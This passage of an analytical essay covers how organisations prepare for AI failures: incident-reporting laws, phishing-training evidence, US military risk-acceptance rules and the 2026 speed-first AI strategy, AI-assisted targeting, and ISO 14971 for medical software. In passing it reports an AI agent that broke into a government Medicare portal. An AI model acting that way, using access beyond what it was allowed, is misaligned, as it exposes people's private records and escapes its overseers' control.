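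The Australian minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected platform, and the government told departments to review their outdated systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The government could have taken both steps before the breach. It had already advised its agencies that advanced AI increases the risk from old systems.

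### Who has to report an incident

Notifying an organisation of a security flaw in its server helps that organisation, while a report to a public authority can also help others with the same flaw. So far, the legal duties to report to an authority are narrow.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The provider may send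 an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is the rule OpenAI says it learned in Australia. For AI that is itself a medical device, the Article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries. The EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will not yet produce many reports.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. CNAS doubts that voluntary arrangements can fill the federal gap, because these already face obstacles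 and companies will share less as the downsides of openness grow.

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside both Article 73 and the Californian law. The agent was an internal prototype that nobody had placed on the market, and California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk. Legislators wrote these rules for disasters, but most of the incidents organisations can learn from are smaller.

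Australia may go further. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted every recommendation of its review on 10 November. One of these, which has no start date, asks the government only to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting in time can expect some protection from penalties, and that the government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Such a crime would conflict with the aim of prompt reporting, because a company that fears prosecution for what it finds has a reason not to search its old records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Protecting companies that search and report promptly would reduce that problem, much as similar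 protection did for airline pilots.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that countries can compare AI incidents. It has 29 items, such as the date, the kind of harm and the type of AI system, and seven of them are mandatory. Using the framework is voluntary, and it gives nobody a reason to report an incident.

The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The monitor therefore could not have included the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it in late September. The database lists a case in which personal data of applicants to a New South Wales housing programme ended up in ChatGPT in March 2025, and the agency did not tell the public until almost seven months later. The OECD's monitor also leaves out events that don't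 meet its definition of an incident. It did not count the July outage because the outage caused no injury, rights violation or similar harm. That is reasonable for a list of harms, but it means the list contains little information about near-misses.

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents goes unreported, but there is an estimate for ordinary medical harm in hospitals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' incident reports and estimated that staff had reported about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often left events out because they did not think they needed to report them. If hospitals reported AI errors at the same rate, 20 reports would mean about 140 events. There is no good reason to expect better reporting of AI errors, because a clerk who finds a message with the wrong label may simply correct it and move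 on.

### Training people to notice

Organisations turn to awareness training first, and Bernardi and colleagues give anti-phishing courses as an example of defence. Phishing emails are designed to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Researchers have tested anti-phishing training on a large scale in a hospital system.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to a control group without training or to one of several kinds of training that appeared when someone clicked on one of the emails. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer failures per 1,000 people. How recently an employee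 had completed the compulsory annual course made no significant difference.

The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, more than half of the employees clicked at least once. Most employees who got training spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

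The trial measured clicks on simulated emails at one organisation, and a better course might prevent more of them. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on the training organisations actually buy. An attacker who writes to 1,000 employees needs only one to click, so 183 clicks are hardly better for the hospital than 200.

There seems to be no comparable randomised trial of training about AI risks, in 2026 or earlier.

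A course that tells clerks to distrust the assistant would probably help just as little, because they see it produce correct labels all day and learn to trust it. Training can do more when people lack a specific fact that they can act on. For example, telling staff that they must not paste patients' records into a public chatbot can help if the hospital gives them an approved tool for the same job.

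Staff awareness may be more useful for detecting attacks than for preventing them. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Training after a click did not make people more resistant to phishing and may have made them more likely to click again. But when employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, they detected new campaigns quickly, and they kept using it throughout the study. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The report then has to reach someone who can act on it quickly, so an inbox that staff open once a day is not enough.

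### Harm that is too fast or permanent

Preparedness has limits. An alarm that goes off after two days is useless for a morphine pump that can kill within minutes, and no response plan can bring back a patient or make a stolen psychiatric record secret again. Attacks are also getting faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI's email lay unread for 36 hours, which would have been far too long against an attacker that fast.

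A response does not always have to wait for a person. Conventional code can stop the pump when the dose in the past hour reaches a limit, or suspend an email assistant that tries to open 50 records in a minute. Designers can also add delays that give people time to act. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes, a clerk can cancel a letter to the wrong patient before it is sent. An organisation can also limit the damage in advance, for instance by giving an agent access to only one clinic's records, so that little can be stolen even if the theft is instant.

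These measures do not work if the first failure is itself the catastrophe, as with the hypothetical ambulance system or a released pathogen. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on the technology, and for such harms the controls have to provide nearly all the protection. If they cannot, good emergency plans do not justify deployment.

A second objection is that preparedness takes money and attention away from prevention. A hospital that spends £9,000 on rereading messages cannot spend it on a better model, and managers who feel protected may take more risks, as Sagan warned about extra guards. Preparedness also shifts the burden of a failure away from whoever caused it. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight on a problem that OpenAI had caused, and patients would bear the burden if a supplier's faulty software forced a hospital to use its fallback.

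Bernardi and colleagues compare the choice with climate policy, where about 27% of spending goes to adaptation and most of the rest to cutting emissions. This shows that governments can pay for both, but not that 27% is the right share for AI. The same work often serves both purposes. Replacing the old Medicare portal would have prevented this breach, and the response to the breach got the replacement started. Australian Department of Home Affairs guidance calls basic security measures the government's most effective defence. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that agencies do not need the most advanced models to protect themselves.

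The objection about shifted costs is harder to answer, because a developer has less reason to prevent failures when other people pay to recover from them. Contracts can correct some of this problem. The hospitals could require their supplier to pay for manual sorting whenever a faulty update forces them to switch the assistant off, and to phone the duty manager within a day of finding a fault. Services Australia had no contract covering the agent that broke into its portal, so only a law could have given it similar rights.

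## National security: who accepts the risk, and the argument for speed

Armed forces use machines that are designed to be dangerous, so they had to decide long ago who may accept a risk, and at what rank. The United States has separate procedures for accidents, software security and weapons that can pick their own targets. All three take time, and in 2026 the government decided that such procedures were holding AI back.

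### Who signs for which risk

Engineers on American weapons programmes follow the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard for everything from ships to software. They first put each hazard into one of four severity categories. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant, irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. It is "critical" if, for example, it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. "Marginal" injuries make someone miss at least a day of work, and "negligible" ones don't. The engineers then choose a probability level from A to F. The percentages in this table are examples from the standard, and a programme may define others.

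| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
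| F, eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The level of a risk determines who can accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a programme manager may accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, often a general or admiral, who oversees a group of programmes. Only the head of procurement for a service, such as the Army, may accept a high risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the units that will use the system must also agree. Slides published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, explain that this representative must be a peer of the person accepting the risk. If that person is a general, for instance, the representative must be one too, since a colonel would find it hard to refuse a general.

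Someone has to sign for the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard, including during tests. The rule dates from 2007, and other NDIA slides link it to the removal of the term "residual mishap risk" from the 2012 standard. That term meant the risk left after engineers had tried everything to reduce it, but soldiers may be near a prototype long before then.

Level F means that the mishap cannot occur. The standard allows this level only when the hazard is no longer present, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot be used to reach it. The American armed forces therefore treat eliminating individual hazards as an ordinary result of design.

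The standard has changed little since 2012. A catalogue lists the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) as the most current version. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the change mainly added harm to civilians as a consideration, as part of a plan that also called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. According to NDIA, a working group counted 62 gaps in the standard in 2024 and discussed a successor. The Department of the Air Force's supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

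### A gun that mistakes a helicopter for a drone

Suppose an air base installs a gun with AI software that recognises small drones. One hazard is that the software mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone and the gun fires. The crew could die, so the severity is catastrophic. The engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of this happening during the gun's service life, which is probability level C. Together, these ratings make the risk high, so the Army's head of procurement would have to decide whether to accept it.

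The engineers add a lock, written in conventional code, that stops the gun when the target answers a friendly identification signal. Transponders sometimes fail, so the chance falls only to 1 in 5,000, which is level D. A programme executive officer can now sign for the risk. If the base replaces the gun with a radio jammer, the gun can't shoot down the helicopter and this hazard moves to level F. But drones that fly without a radio link will get through, and the jammer may interfere with the helicopter's own radio. As long as the gun stays, the risk never falls below medium, no matter how rare the error is, so somebody always has to sign for it.

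The matrix is coarse. Level D covers probabilities from one in a million to one in a thousand. With 500 guns in service, the lower probability gives a 0.05% chance that at least one of them shoots down a helicopter, and the higher gives about 39%, yet the same officer accepts the risk in both cases. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a mishap that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills a thousand.

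The engineers also have no obvious source for a figure like 1 in 200. The Department of Defense recognises that software failure rates are hard to estimate, so engineers also grade software by how much control it has and how severe a mishap could be. A higher grade requires more thorough analysis and testing. For software that acts on its own and could cause a catastrophe, engineers have to examine the code itself. They can do that for the identification lock, but the drone recogniser gets its behaviour from weights, so reading its code reveals little, and the officer who signs for it relies mostly on tests.

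### Authorisation to operate

MIL-STD-882E covers unintentional mishaps. A different official has to accept the risk that an enemy could break into the gun's computer. A military computer system needs an authorisation to operate (ATO) before it goes into use. The system's owner describes it and the damage a breach would do, and installs security controls to match. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses that remain. The authorising official then accepts the remaining risk, sets conditions or refuses. An ATO traditionally lasts up to three years, although a system under constant monitoring can keep one for longer.

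An ATO is mostly evidence that a system is hard for outsiders to break into and that its data are protected. A chatbot can have a valid ATO and still invent a grid reference. An enemy can also attack the gun without breaking into any computer, by painting a drone so that the recogniser takes it for a bird. Neither procedure fits this kind of attack well.

The process has a reputation for being slow, partly because offices repeat one another's work. Even after the Navy has authorised a program, the Air Force may want its own assessment. The remedy, called reciprocity, is for one office to accept another's evidence.

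The department has also added some checks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for safety or security. For proprietary software, they may use only AI services with formal cybersecurity approval, and they must record which models and versions they used.

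### Human judgement over the use of force

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* has governed autonomous weapons since 2012. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

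Under the 2023 version, senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before it goes into service. Among other things, they check that testing is realistic and that the weapon stops, or asks an operator, when it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander set. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base against attacks too fast for people to handle, so the gun in the example might not need this review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

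*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. A defender of the directive can answer that requiring approval of every shot would make it impossible to stop a salvo of missiles. That is a good reason for flexibility in missile defence, but the directive's "appropriate" standard also applies to weapons that hunt people over hours, where a commander would have time to decide.

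In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

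Britain puts more of the responsibility on commanders than the United States does. After the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, the British Ministry of Defence introduced "duty holders" for military flying, from the head of the service down to the station commander. They are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and they can stop the flying. In the American system, procurement officials sign to accept the risk, with the users' agreement. American engineers have to reduce a risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", which makes it easier to cite a deadline as a reason not to reduce it further. The two countries are closer on autonomous weapons, where British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American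 wording.

### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an AI strategy for the whole department. In it, he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues what its developers or users intend.

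Hegseth therefore orders the department's AI office to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He wants "blockers" removed in areas including authorisations to operate, testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He also wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

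One of the strategy's seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models, so the same model error could appear in many offices at once.

On 28 September, Hegseth extended the approach to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This rule is better than January's because it leaves the result open. But whoever rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which gives a hesitant reviewer a reason to approve. Officials also have to grant interim approval when tests suggest that a risk is low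 or manageable.

A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This will save time, and it is sensible for the gun if "the same use" includes the surroundings. A review at a desert post with two helicopter flights a week is weak evidence of safety at an air base with two hundred a day. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

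### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

Trump's memorandum of 5 June applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces a Biden-era memorandum and rests on four pillars:

- Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and giving staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to military and intelligence work, from several suppliers.
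- Assurance means that the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test them.
- Accountability means that commanders and heads of agencies answer for lawful use and for citizens' rights.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on rights "lip service".

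The assurance pillar has more content than these readings suggest. Trump gave the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk. They also had to propose standard testing methods. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it includes plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it. If the agencies do this well, they will know more about their models than most hospitals know about theirs.

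Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry (2026) are less hopeful. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, they object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funds to it. The objection about responsibility is slightly overstated, since Trump did name the officials who have to write the strategy and the test methods. But he did not name anyone to carry out the tests, which is most of the work. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, although it comes from the January strategy. Both documents apply to the Pentagon, so its staff face the same pressure either way.

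### What two months of testing cost

The argument for speed can be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose a new AI tool would bring an army 2 units of benefit a month, and that it has a 6% chance of causing a failure that costs 100 units. Two months of testing forgo 4 units. If the tests let engineers cut the chance of failure from 6% to 1%, they save 5% of 100, or 5 units, and are worth it. If the chance falls only to 3%, they save 3 units and are not. In general, testing is worth the delay if

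fall in probability × size of the loss > benefit per month × months of delay.

The army also has to decide how long to test. Early tests usually find the commonest faults, so each further month tends to achieve less:

| Months of testing | Benefit forgone | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1% | 1 | 5 |
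| 3 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 6.8 |

With these figures, one month of testing is better than two, two months are better than none, and three months are worse than none.

All these numbers are invented. The public texts of the January strategy and NSPM-11 don't estimate the benefit per month, the probability of failure, the size of the loss or how much testing would reduce the risk, though their classified annexes may. Hegseth states the result of the comparison as something the department "must accept". He also orders officials to measure how fast they deploy models, how much staff use them and what they contribute to missions, which would help to estimate the benefit lost to delay. He orders no count of errors or harm, so after a year the department may know that side of the inequality quite well but still know very little about the other. The test methods that Trump ordered in June could correct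 this.

The case for the 30-day deadline is weaker once an army has a working model. Suppose the current model brings 2 units of benefit a month and its successor would bring 2.2. The army would lose only 0.4 units by testing the successor for two months, because it could keep using the old model in the meantime. The tests are worth it if they cut the chance of a 100-unit loss by more than 0.4 percentage points. Delaying an update usually loses less than delaying a first tool, so there is less benefit in a rule that hurries updates. An army can also use a new model for travel claims straight away and test it longer before using it to help choose targets.

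### Rivals, and soldiers who wait

Supporters of speed have a serious argument, because in a war each month of having a new system can bring a very large benefit. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. An army that takes two years to approve a defence against drones will lose soldiers it could have saved. Hegseth, announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, complained that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. Trump's memorandum also says that AI can enable precise operations that do less harm to civilians.

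Slow Pentagon procedures have led to deaths before. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were killing many of them. The department did not make the vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007. Economists later disputed how many lives they saved compared with cheaper armoured trucks, but nobody doubted that the bombs were killing people every week. Most AI tools have no comparable public record of the harm caused by delay.

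Field use can also reveal faults that no test would find, and Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days. This works well when mistakes are small and visible, such as when staff notice that a planning tool has put a fuel depot on the wrong side of a river, but it works badly when no one can see a mistake until a house has been destroyed.

The argument for moving fast to stay ahead of rivals depends on how they respond. If America gives up two months of testing and gains a lead, it may be safer overall. But if China then does the same, the lead disappears and each country still carries the extra five points of risk. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made this case in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority does not guarantee security, because militaries that race one another will deploy complex systems they do not fully understand. He expected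 this to lead to accidents, unexpected interactions and sabotage, whose effects may cross borders as a computer virus does. He had little faith in keeping a human in the loop as a safeguard, because that human depends on machines for information. He wanted armed forces to plan for failures and to agree with rivals on how to report and contain them.

Danzig gives no probabilities either, so his paper can't settle whether a particular system needs two more months of testing. Supporters of speed can also reply that a rival may skip the tests whatever America does. But America gains only from systems that work when it needs them, and a rival's decision to skip tests is no evidence that America's systems will work.

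Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste can slow adoption, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. They welcome the removal of old barriers as long overdue, but object that the Pentagon expanded its list of AI suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight in May without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. The department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its lead projects, which is consistent with their argument, although projects miss deadlines for many reasons.

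### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British inquiry found that in the first shootdown, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and showed it coming towards the battery. The criteria for that class were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The aircraft's identification signal probably wasn't working. The battery had only indirect contact with its headquarters because part of its communications equipment was still in transit. Its crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but had not been trained to recognise false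 alarms.

The Patriot case is a well-documented error by an automated system, in which several safeguards failed together, as in the accidents Perrow described. It is evidence about how people act when they have seconds to overrule a machine, but not about how often a modern neural network errs, because the Patriot followed rules that programmers had written.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, with about 60 Patriot units in the area. Patriots may have had millions of chances to detect a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two shootdowns amount to one fatal error per million sightings. Even an error rate that low can lead to deaths when there are so many sightings. The panel also credited the system with engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, so switching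 it off would have been dangerous too.

More testing might not have saved the three airmen, because tests reduce a risk only if somebody acts on the results. According to the panel, exercises had already shown that the identification equipment performed poorly.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

Maven is a Pentagon program, built around software from Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing press reports, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The system generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Maven has since reportedly become fast enough for 5,000 targets a day.

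A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people shared the checking around the clock, each could spend about 29 minutes on a target, or less than six minutes at 5,000 targets a day. The actual staffing and checking times are not public, so these figures don't show that the checks were careless. They do show that if a commander adds targets without adding staff, human judgement quickly becomes the bottleneck and then a formality, even though a human is still in the loop.

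The public record includes figures for speed but no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,000 targets were wrong, how many of those the reviewers caught, or how well people would have done without Claude. If 1% of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target, that would be 130 strikes; at 0.1%, it would be 13. Anyone who calls the campaign a success for AI, or calls it reckless, is guessing at that percentage.

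A strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV reports the strike alongside the new targeting doctrine but does not connect it with AI. A wrong target can come from an old map, a tired analyst, an AI model or a combination of these. The strike was a terrible failure, but until investigators publish the cause, it is not evidence that AI failed.

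A commander needs to know how often analysts and software together make mistakes on the kind of targets he will face, and published test results help only a little. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Those results are for image recognition and date from before the Pentagon added Claude. In 2021, an Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that was right perhaps 25% of the time when shown targets from a new angle, though its confidence was about what would be expected of a program that is right 90% of the time. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark tests a model's recall, while an analyst's assistant can look things up in intelligence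 files.

### Secrets, and who sets the limits

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that a recogniser fails in snow would attack in snow. But secrecy also hides how often the Barrier Removal Board has waived a test, which risks officers have accepted and what inquiries into bad strikes have found. Sagan showed how such secrecy kept nuclear near-misses from the people who could have learned from them. The Pentagon could publish the number of waivers and of serious AI errors each year without describing any weakness, and let inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances see the rest.

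Hegseth also decided that companies should not set the limits. His strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and Trump's memorandum bars any company from being able to switch off a system that the armed forces depend on. Anthropic had tried to enforce its own limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, which led to a dispute and then to the longer list of suppliers. There is a good argument for denying companies this control, because the government answers to voters and a supplier who could disable a system in the middle of a battle would be a hazard. But a company knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, so a contract that overrides the company's restrictions should at least require it to report those weaknesses.

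If the law is the only limit, it matters which rules Congress has written into it. The department can change or waive MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09, because they are its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step in Congress towards putting rules into law. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive a test required by statute, even to field a system faster.

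## Healthcare: assessing a system before it is used on patients

Makers of medical devices already have to meet legal requirements. Before a company can sell software that helps doctors diagnose patients, it usually has to convince a regulator or an approved inspection body that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most companies do so by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which was first published in 2000 and reached its third edition in 2019. It shares its definitions of harm, hazard and risk with Guide 51.

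Suppose a company develops software that examines CT scans of the head and moves any scan with a suspected brain bleed to the front of the radiologists' reading queue. The radiologists still read every scan. A bleed can kill or disable a patient within hours, so it helps to read that patient's scan early.

### ISO 14971, step by step

Under ISO 14971, a device maker's top managers decide how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The standard sets no numerical limit on risk, but the managers have to consider the law, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. The criteria go into a plan before the engineers assess any risks, so that nobody can later adjust them to fit the results.

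The company then describes the intended use, including the illness, the patients, the users and the setting. The bleed software, for example, might be intended for adult emergency patients in hospitals with a radiologist on duty day and night. The company also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital leaving all unflagged scans until the morning. Sabotage is usually outside the scope of the standard, but van Vroonhoven, who led the group that revised it, notes that hacking can be foreseeable.

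Next, the engineers look for hazards, both in normal operation and when something is broken. The software may miss a bleed, raise a false alarm that delays another patient, or attach a result to the wrong scan. The server may stop at night without anyone noticing. One hazard can lead to several harms, which the engineers have to assess separately. For example, if the software misses a bleed, the radiologist may find it late or not at all.

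To estimate a risk, they can split the probability of harm into two factors:

P = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation, such as an unflagged bleed, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. They also have to look beyond the worst case, because a milder harm may happen so often that it is the larger risk.

The controls follow the order in Guide 51. First, the company might design the software so that it cannot delete a scan from the queue or mark it as normal. Next, it might add a protective measure that moves any scan to the front of the queue once it has waited 90 minutes. The last control is a warning that an unflagged scan can still show a bleed. The company has to verify that each control is in place, works and creates no new risk.

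The engineers then compare the residual risk of each hazard with the criteria. If a risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the company may examine whether the benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the company has to change the design, restrict the intended use (for example, by excluding a vulnerable group) or abandon the product.

The total risk may be unacceptable even if each individual risk is acceptable. Van Vroonhoven mentions one control having to deal with two independent risks. With the bleed software, a single radiologist on the night shift may be the safeguard against overlooked bleeds, mixed-up patients and a stopped server. Since 2019, the standard has required makers to weigh this overall residual risk directly against the benefits, using a method and criteria they chose in advance. They must also tell users about any significant risk that remains. An authorized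 person signs the final report.

After the product goes on sale, the maker has to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints. It has to act if a new hazard appears, a risk turns out to be higher than estimated, or the benefit is smaller than expected. It also has to reconsider the product when a safer technology becomes available.

### Ten thousand scans

Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 head scans a year and 500 of them show a bleed. The software flags 92% of the bleeds (its sensitivity), or 460. It misses 40, so P1 is 0.4% per scan. If the radiologists still find 95% of those 40, two patients go home or back to the ward with an undiscovered bleed. If the radiologists have come to rely on the software and find only 85%, six patients do.

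| Sensitivity of the software | Bleeds it misses | Radiologists find 95% of these | Radiologists find 85% of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | 40 | 38 found late, 2 never | 34 found late, 6 never |
| 96% | 20 | 19 found late, 1 never | 17 found late, 3 never |

The number of undiscovered bleeds therefore depends on the radiologists as much as on the software. To reduce it from six back to two without changing how the radiologists work, the company would have to raise the software's sensitivity from 92% to about 97.3%. The company can't measure in its laboratory what share of the missed bleeds radiologists catch, because that depends on how tired they are, how many scans they read and how long they have used the software. As with any second safeguard, the 95% has to be measured on cases the first one missed, and those bleeds are probably smaller or fainter than average.

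For the 38 bleeds that the radiologists find late, the delay is a separate harm. Reordering the queue doesn't change the average wait. Suppose scans used to wait an hour on average, and the software also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,500 scans without a bleed. It then flags 935 scans. If these now wait ten minutes, the other 9,065 wait about 65 minutes. Each of the 40 patients whose bleed the software missed then waits about five minutes longer than before, while the 460 others with a bleed wait 50 minutes less. But if the radiologists start to treat unflagged scans as harmless and leave them for four hours, each of the 40 waits three hours longer than before. An audit that counts only undiscovered bleeds would not detect this delay.

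The company can still have a good case for its software. Without it, radiologists who find 95% of all bleeds would miss 25 a year. If an alarm makes them look harder, so that they find 98% of the flagged bleeds, they would miss nine of those. They would also miss two bleeds in the unflagged scans, or six if they rely on the software, for a total of 11 or 15. Reliance would therefore remove some of the software's benefit but not all of it. All these figures are invented, and a buyer should question the 98% first.

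### What the machine-learning guidance adds

ISO 14971 sets out a general procedure for everything from scalpels to pacemakers, so makers have to work out for themselves what can go wrong when software learns from examples. The American association AAMI published guidance on this, TIR34971, in 2023. In June 2026, ISO (2026) published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2. In the final draft, ISO credits the AAMI document as valuable input and states that the new guidance adds no requirements to ISO 14971.

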